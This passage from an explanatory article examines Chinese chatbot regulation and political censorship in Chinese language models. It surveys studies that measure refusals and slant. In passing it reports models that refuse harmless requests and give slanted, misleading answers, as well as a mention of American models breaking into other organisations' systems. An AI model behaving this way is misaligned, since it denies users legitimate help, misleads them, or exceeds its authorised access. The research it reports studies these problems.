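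By 2025 the authorities were also looking at how chatbots affected their users. In June that year Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an app for talking to AI characters, over sexual content and the risk to minors. Enforcement then grew much larger. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in the first stage of a CAC campaign against AI misuse, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. These totals don't show how many of the cases were political.

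On 27 December 2025, the CAC published draft rules on humanlike AI, such as companion chatbots. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Han Kun Law Offices questioned whether it would also cover purely factual conversation. The final version appeared on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), it applies only to continuing emotional interaction and expressly excludes question-and-answer services, work assistants and customer service. A bot that only answered questions and helped people write, as ChatYuan was advertised to do, would mostly fall outside the rules.

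The final version is tougher than the draft in other ways. It bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, where the draft had asked for a guardian's consent to emotional companionship. It also adds fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000); the draft had none of its own. It keeps the familiar political prohibitions alongside newer ones on encouraging self-harm and on flattering users into dependence. App stores must check a service's assessment and filing before listing it.

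Filing has become routine. Article 17 mentions only security assessments and algorithm filing, but the CAC also keeps a register of the generative AI services themselves. By 31 October 2026 it held 1,245 services, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions that use an already filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. The corresponding figures at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). A startup in ClueAI's position can now either take its own model through the full filing or build on another company's filed model.

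Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no single national AI law in early November 2026. On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster legislation, along with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The agency had made much the same promise about the law on 31 July, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The November plans include transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can experiment under supervision. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) linked the announcement to incidents that year in which American models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

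### Did ChatYuan shape the rules?

No official or drafter is known to have cited ChatYuan as a reason for any of these rules. Neither the April draft nor the Interim Measures names a company or an incident, and ClueAI is not among the many organisations listed as drafters of TC260-003 and the national standard. On its own, this is weak evidence that ChatYuan didn't influence the rules, because regulations rarely name the embarrassing incidents that prompted them and a company can inspire a rule without helping to write it.

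The case that the suspension influenced the draft rests mainly on timing. The draft came two months later, from a regulator concerned about what chatbots might generate. Its article on bad answers also fits the episode, because it required retraining in addition to content filtering, and ChatYuan had just shown how little a keyword filter could do. But the regulator could have reached the same conclusion from a few hours of using ChatGPT.

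The Deep Synthesis Provisions are stronger evidence against the claim. Officials issued them in November 2022, before ChatYuan launched, and they already covered most of what went wrong with it. Huang and colleagues singled out the April draft's treatment of training data and accuracy as novel, but the ChatYuan screenshots were embarrassing mainly for their political content.

ChatGPT is a much better explanation for the timing. It was the subject of the February order and the background to Reuters' report on the draft. State media were also attacking it, with China Daily warning that it could help the US government spread disinformation. By then Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had all announced plans for chatbots. These companies could reach far more people than ClueAI could, so regulators had good reason to want rules in place before those chatbots launched, whatever happened to ChatYuan.

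If ChatYuan influenced anything, it was most likely the February instruction to report new chatbots before launch. The instruction became public about two weeks after the suspension, and the officials who wrote it could have used ChatYuan as a recent example of a Chinese chatbot going wrong in public. But Baidu's launch was only weeks away, which was reason enough to ask for advance notice.

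## How other chatbots have handled political questions

Tencent had a similar case in 2017, when its QQ messaging app offered two chatbots, Tencent's own BabyQ and Microsoft's Xiaobing. BabyQ reportedly answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and Xiaobing reportedly told users that its Chinese dream was to go to America. Tencent then removed both from QQ. *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2024), a study of innovation and censorship in Chinese language models, cites a China Digital Times headline about a Tencent robot under repair after "reactionary remarks". It also cites a November 2016 headline to the effect that Xiaobing knew things it couldn't say, so that bot probably had some restrictions before the 2017 incident.

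### Ernie Bot, iFlytek and a Taiwanese mix-up

Baidu released Ernie Bot in March 2023. ChatYuan's founder had expected it to go offline quickly too, but Ito and Takaguchi note that it drew much attention without any conspicuous scandal.

Ernie Bot mostly avoided answering political questions. In the replies that foreign reporters published in 2023, it changed the subject, said it did not know, repeated the official line or ended the conversation. It ended the conversation when asked "Who is Xi Jinping?" When the New York Times asked whether Russia had invaded Ukraine, the bot replied that a military conflict was under way.

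Ernie Bot also avoided questions about the economy. When the BBC asked whether it was a sign of weakness that the government had stopped publishing youth unemployment data, the bot replied that it didn't know how to answer, according to the excerpt in Language Log's *Chatbot censorship in China* (2023). Voice of America got a similar reply even when it asked about China's current economic advantages. The bot also declined to say whether 200 *jin* (100 kilograms) of wheat is heavy, apparently because Xi tells a story about carrying that much as a young man.

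Chatbots can also fail to answer political questions for reasons other than censorship. The BBC had also asked why Xi was skipping a G20 summit. A reader of Language Log asked ChatGPT the same question, and it couldn't answer either, because its training data ended in September 2021.

iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, had a worse time. On 24 October 2023 its shares fell by nearly 10 per cent at one point, after reports that its AI had described Mao Zedong as narrow-minded and intolerant. Ito and Takaguchi found no official penalty afterwards. Investors did the damage, presumably because they expected a penalty.

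That same month Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, withdrew the trial version of its language model CKIP-LLaMA-2-7b because it had answered some questions as if its users were in China. When asked for the date of National Day, it gave China's, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. It also reportedly gave China's national anthem and used China's constitution to answer questions about the constitution. *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (Ting and Chung, 2023) reports that the researchers had built the model on Meta's Llama 2, mostly using traditional-character Wikipedia pages, abstracts of Taiwanese theses and an open collection of Chinese instructions. Some users blamed data from China. The researcher in charge said that the model was not designed for such questions and that generative AI is prone to "hallucinations".

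Nobody had to order this withdrawal, and the answers seem to have been unintentional. Small models pick up a great deal from whatever text is most plentiful in their training data, so answers that look like dissent from ChatYuan, or propaganda from another bot, may only reflect that text.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released R1, an open-weights model that matched much more expensive American models on many tasks. Journalists soon asked it political questions. Meduza's *‘Certain topics are temporarily restricted’* collects tests run in Russian by its own staff and by Holod Media, another independent outlet.

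DeepSeek was fairly direct about Ukraine. It wrote that, in the view of Ukraine and most other countries, Russia started the war and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. It then gave Russia's claim that it was responding to threats. The chatbot from the Russian company Yandex pointed to its search results, and GigaChat, from the Russian bank Sber, replied that the topic was restricted.

DeepSeek was much less forthcoming on Chinese subjects. It called Taiwan part of the People's Republic, and when Holod asked why people compare Xi to Winnie the Pooh, it replied that Xi was a respected leader. It refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests in Chinese or English, but discussed them in Russian. GigaChat was even more cautious and would not discuss Winnie the Pooh at all. Meduza says this was not a scientific test, and it involved only a handful of questions.

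DeepSeek stayed online in China. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met China's premier in January 2025 and attended a symposium with Xi Jinping in February, according to the China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media. By the end of February, a monitoring service had counted 72 local governments adapting the company's model for their own use. The China Media Project suspects that this success brought closer political supervision, and DeepSeek's next releases became more restrictive.

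### The layers in later services

ClueAI had apparently relied on a keyword filter. On 24 August 2023, nine days after the Interim Measures took effect, Baidu's security division published a white paper describing much more extensive controls. According to Ito and Takaguchi's summary, the company cleans the training data, fine-tunes the model (trains it further on chosen examples), sorts questions by risk and checks answers for sensitive words.

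The white paper also covers leading questions, which can lead to a risky answer without looking risky themselves. One example is the question of which countries have diplomatic relations with Taiwan. In another, a parent taking a child to Beijing asks which areas to avoid. Baidu's system makes such questions harmless before the model answers them.

| Layer | When it acts | What a user may notice | In downloaded weights? |
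|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned training data | Before training | Gaps in knowledge | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | After the main training | A polite refusal or the official line | Yes |
| Check on the question | Before the model replies | An error message or a new topic | No |
| Check on the answer | During or after the reply | Text that disappears | No |

360, a Chinese security company with its own chatbot, combined the last two layers. In June 2023 its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented a slide describing software that checks both the user's question and the model's answer against a list of sensitive words, and ends the conversation if it finds a match. The company collects these conversations and samples them regularly, and people and a supervising department review the results. The list updates every ten minutes, while TC260 later recommended weekly updates.

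A keyword list can be updated quickly when a new scandal or nickname appears, but it only matches words, so it misses criticism that contains no banned terms. ChatYuan's "not optimistic" answer got through for this reason, which is one argument for training the model itself to avoid such answers. Baidu and Alibaba now sell these protections to other companies, so a startup no longer has to build all of them.

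### Counting refusals

Ito and Takaguchi made one of the first systematic measurements of how chatbots handle political questions. They downloaded 12 open models, eight from China and four versions of Meta's Llama, and asked each one 50 sensitive questions in Chinese, three times per question. Of the 1,800 answers, 161 were blank or gibberish. The researchers counted any other answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "as an AI language model" or "sorry".

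The Chinese models refused 15.2 per cent of the time, and Llama 0.16 per cent. Policy questions had the highest refusal rate, at 18.2 per cent, and questions about ethnic minorities, democracy movements and senior politicians were also refused often. Questions about the economy and diplomacy, the subjects of ChatYuan's two best-known answers, were not among the most refused.

Llama's near-perfect score is based only on how rarely it refused to answer, so wrong answers count as successes. For example, Llama described Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for democratic reform, as a constitution that the Communist Party issued in 1921.

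Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, used a larger test that also checked accuracy. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused about 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 2.8 per cent.

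The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution can't explain all of it. The language of the question can't either, since it made less difference than where the model came from. ChatGLM, the most open of the four, was also the only one tested in a version from before the Interim Measures took effect. The rules could explain its greater openness, but ChatGLM also came from a university, and Pan and Xu do not claim that regulation caused the difference.

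In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with peaceful, lawful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They also refused requests for help mobilising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the mobilisation supported the government.

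That pattern resembles older findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated many complaints but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The models, however, also refused some plain criticism. A company held responsible for its model's output has little reason to allow complaints, even useful ones.

The same study shows why simple national averages can mislead. It compared responses to harmful political requests with responses to other harmful requests, and the results suggested that Chinese models were especially strict about politics, by 18.4 percentage points relative to American ones. But with only four models on each side, shuffling the national labels at random produced a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the gap disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini. Pan and Xu found a much clearer gap because they used a different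 kind of question. American companies have no reason to refuse to say who a Chinese dissident is, whereas they do have reasons to refuse help with a military coup.

### False and one-sided answers

Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the key facts entirely, which are harder to notice than refusals. These made up about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's replies, against 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. It's hard to tell from a single answer like that whether the model withheld the facts or had never learned them.

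Newer models seem to refuse fewer political questions but slant their answers more. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that refusals in Alibaba's Qwen family fell from 25 per cent to zero over three generations, while the slant of its answers towards official narratives rose to the maximum score. Anyone counting only refusals would have concluded that Qwen was no longer censored. However, another AI model scored the slant, and Frank found that AI judges detect political evasion two to three times as often as people do, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

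DeepSeek moved in a similar direction. SpeechMap, a non-profit project, put 50 questions that are sensitive in China to successive versions, and the China Media Project reports the share of complete answers in Chinese:

| Version | Release | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 52% |
| R1 | January 2025 | 30% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 2% |

Two per cent of 50 questions is one question. Most of R1-0528's other replies were evasions rather than refusals, often in the language of a government spokesperson. In English, this version was slightly more open than the original R1.

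The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI is hardly neutral, since its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary celebrating American dominance. The underlying rates were also modest. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

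Tests have produced different results on how much the language of a question matters. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen on about 30 topics for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, and got almost identical results in Chinese, English, French and Japanese. It used the companies' own chatbots, whose filters outside the model may apply in every language.

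Chinese models also differ from one another. *It's the humans, not the data*, a 2026 study of geopolitical bias, found that Qwen 2.5 strongly favoured China over Western countries, while Baichuan favoured it only over Venezuela and Indonesia, and GLM was mildly unfavourable to China in every comparison. The study traces the bias to the later stages of training, when a company shapes the model's behaviour. Training data plays a part too. Osmonbekov (2026) describes research in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in AI training data, and reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave friendlier answers about Beijing in Chinese than in English, although no Chinese regulator had asked for this.

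### The hosted service and the downloaded weights

Testing a chatbot through its app tests the software around the model as well as the model itself. Meyer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that DeepSeek's app began to write about the Tiananmen massacre, then deleted the text and offered to talk about something else. RSF saw a whole list of Chinese Nobel laureates disappear when the bot reached the name "Liu". The model evidently produced these answers, and a check on the output then removed them.

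DeepSeek's paid API for developers also had a filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested it with questions in Chinese on 646 sensitive topics. Sometimes the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which was similar to ChatYuan's message about "rule-breaking terms".

Downloading a model removes these outer checks but not the effects of its training. Meyer ran a small version of R1 on a laptop, and it discussed Tiananmen and the repression of the Uyghurs but balked at a question about whether Xi had done anything bad. DeepSeek had made this version by training another company's smaller model on R1's output, so it was only an indirect test of R1. Stronger evidence comes from *R1dacted* (2025), which examined the censorship in R1's own weights. *R1dacted* also tested DeepSeek V3 on Microsoft's cloud, using 10,030 questions chosen because R1 censored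 them. V3 censored about 13 per cent of these, and only 48 of its replies were outright refusals. The 13 per cent figure is not V3's general rate of censorship, because the questions were not a random sample.

Researchers still disagree about whether the slant survives when another developer builds on a Chinese model. Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official "guidance". But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the American company CTGT trained a model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and that the new model did not inherit DeepSeek's political refusals. CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts but only one pair of models, and the training material was about finance, so the result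 shows that the slant can fail to carry over, but not that it usually fails to.

### ChatYuan's two questions today

Chatbots' answers about Ukraine are better documented. Besides Meduza's test in Russian, *Echoes of Power* (2025) reports DeepSeek's reply when asked whether the conflict is a Russian "special operation". DeepSeek explained that this was Russia's term, and that Ukraine and much of the world regard the war as an unlawful "act of aggression". ChatYuan had used almost the same words but, at least in the screenshot, called it a war of aggression outright, while DeepSeek attributed that view to others.

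A current model might well be less direct in Chinese. When the China Media Project asked R1-0528 in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard, the model replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. It answered questions about the war in Gaza in detail in English but with stock phrases in Chinese. It would probably also use stock phrases in Chinese about Ukraine, but this is an inference from its answers on related subjects.

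There is no known published test of how a model from 2026 answers the question about the economic outlook that was put to ChatYuan. The closest older case is Ernie Bot, which gave no answer about youth unemployment. More recently, when RSF asked DeepSeek about a lead poisoning scandal in July 2025, the chatbot assured it that the government was protecting people's health and had begun to investigate. If a 2026 model followed that pattern, it would probably mention some economic challenges and end by expressing confidence.

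According to Albergotti, financial firms hesitate to use models with Chinese origins partly because they wonder how such a model would describe risk in the Chinese property sector.

### Do political controls make a model less capable?

There are good theoretical reasons to think that political restrictions make chatbots less capable. Money and effort that a company spends on political fine-tuning can't go into mathematics or coding, and a model that learns to avoid sensitive subjects may start to avoid harmless ones. Baidu warns in a white paper that overly strict intervention can badly damage a model's creativity.

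One visible example of this damage is DeepSeek's refusal to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription praising Mao is nearby. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that a sensitive sub-question can make R1 abandon its step-by-step reasoning. CEIAS, a research institute that reviewed this work in 2026, cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time. CrowdStrike reported that the rate rose when a request mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China. If that is right, political training has affected a task unrelated to politics, although nobody has established how.

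On general benchmarks, however, some of the more censored models have scored higher. In Ito and Takaguchi's study, the larger Chinese models did better on tests of knowledge and also refused more. Size could explain both, so a better comparison is between two versions of R1. By the May 2025 version, R1-0528, the model had almost stopped giving complete answers to SpeechMap's questions in Chinese. Between the two versions, its scores on CAISI's tests rose from 25 to 45 per cent on repairing real software and from 73 to 81 per cent on difficult science questions. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model CAISI knew of when it came out in November 2025, and in Chinese it was about as censored as R1-0528.

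These models might have been even better without the controls. However, *Six misconceptions* describes altered versions of R1 that answered political questions and largely kept their benchmark scores, which suggests that the controls are mostly separable from the model's general ability. If the controls had greatly weakened R1, removing them might have raised its scores, though it couldn't have recovered the time and computing power DeepSeek had already spent on them.

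Chinese models trail American ones. In spring 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. Political controls may contribute to the gap, but Chinese companies also have less access to advanced chips, and nobody has separated the two effects. The most direct test would be to train the same large model twice, once with the controls and once without, but no company is known to have published one. The evidence so far suggests that the controls lead to refused or distorted answers but do little or no harm to performance in mathematics and science.
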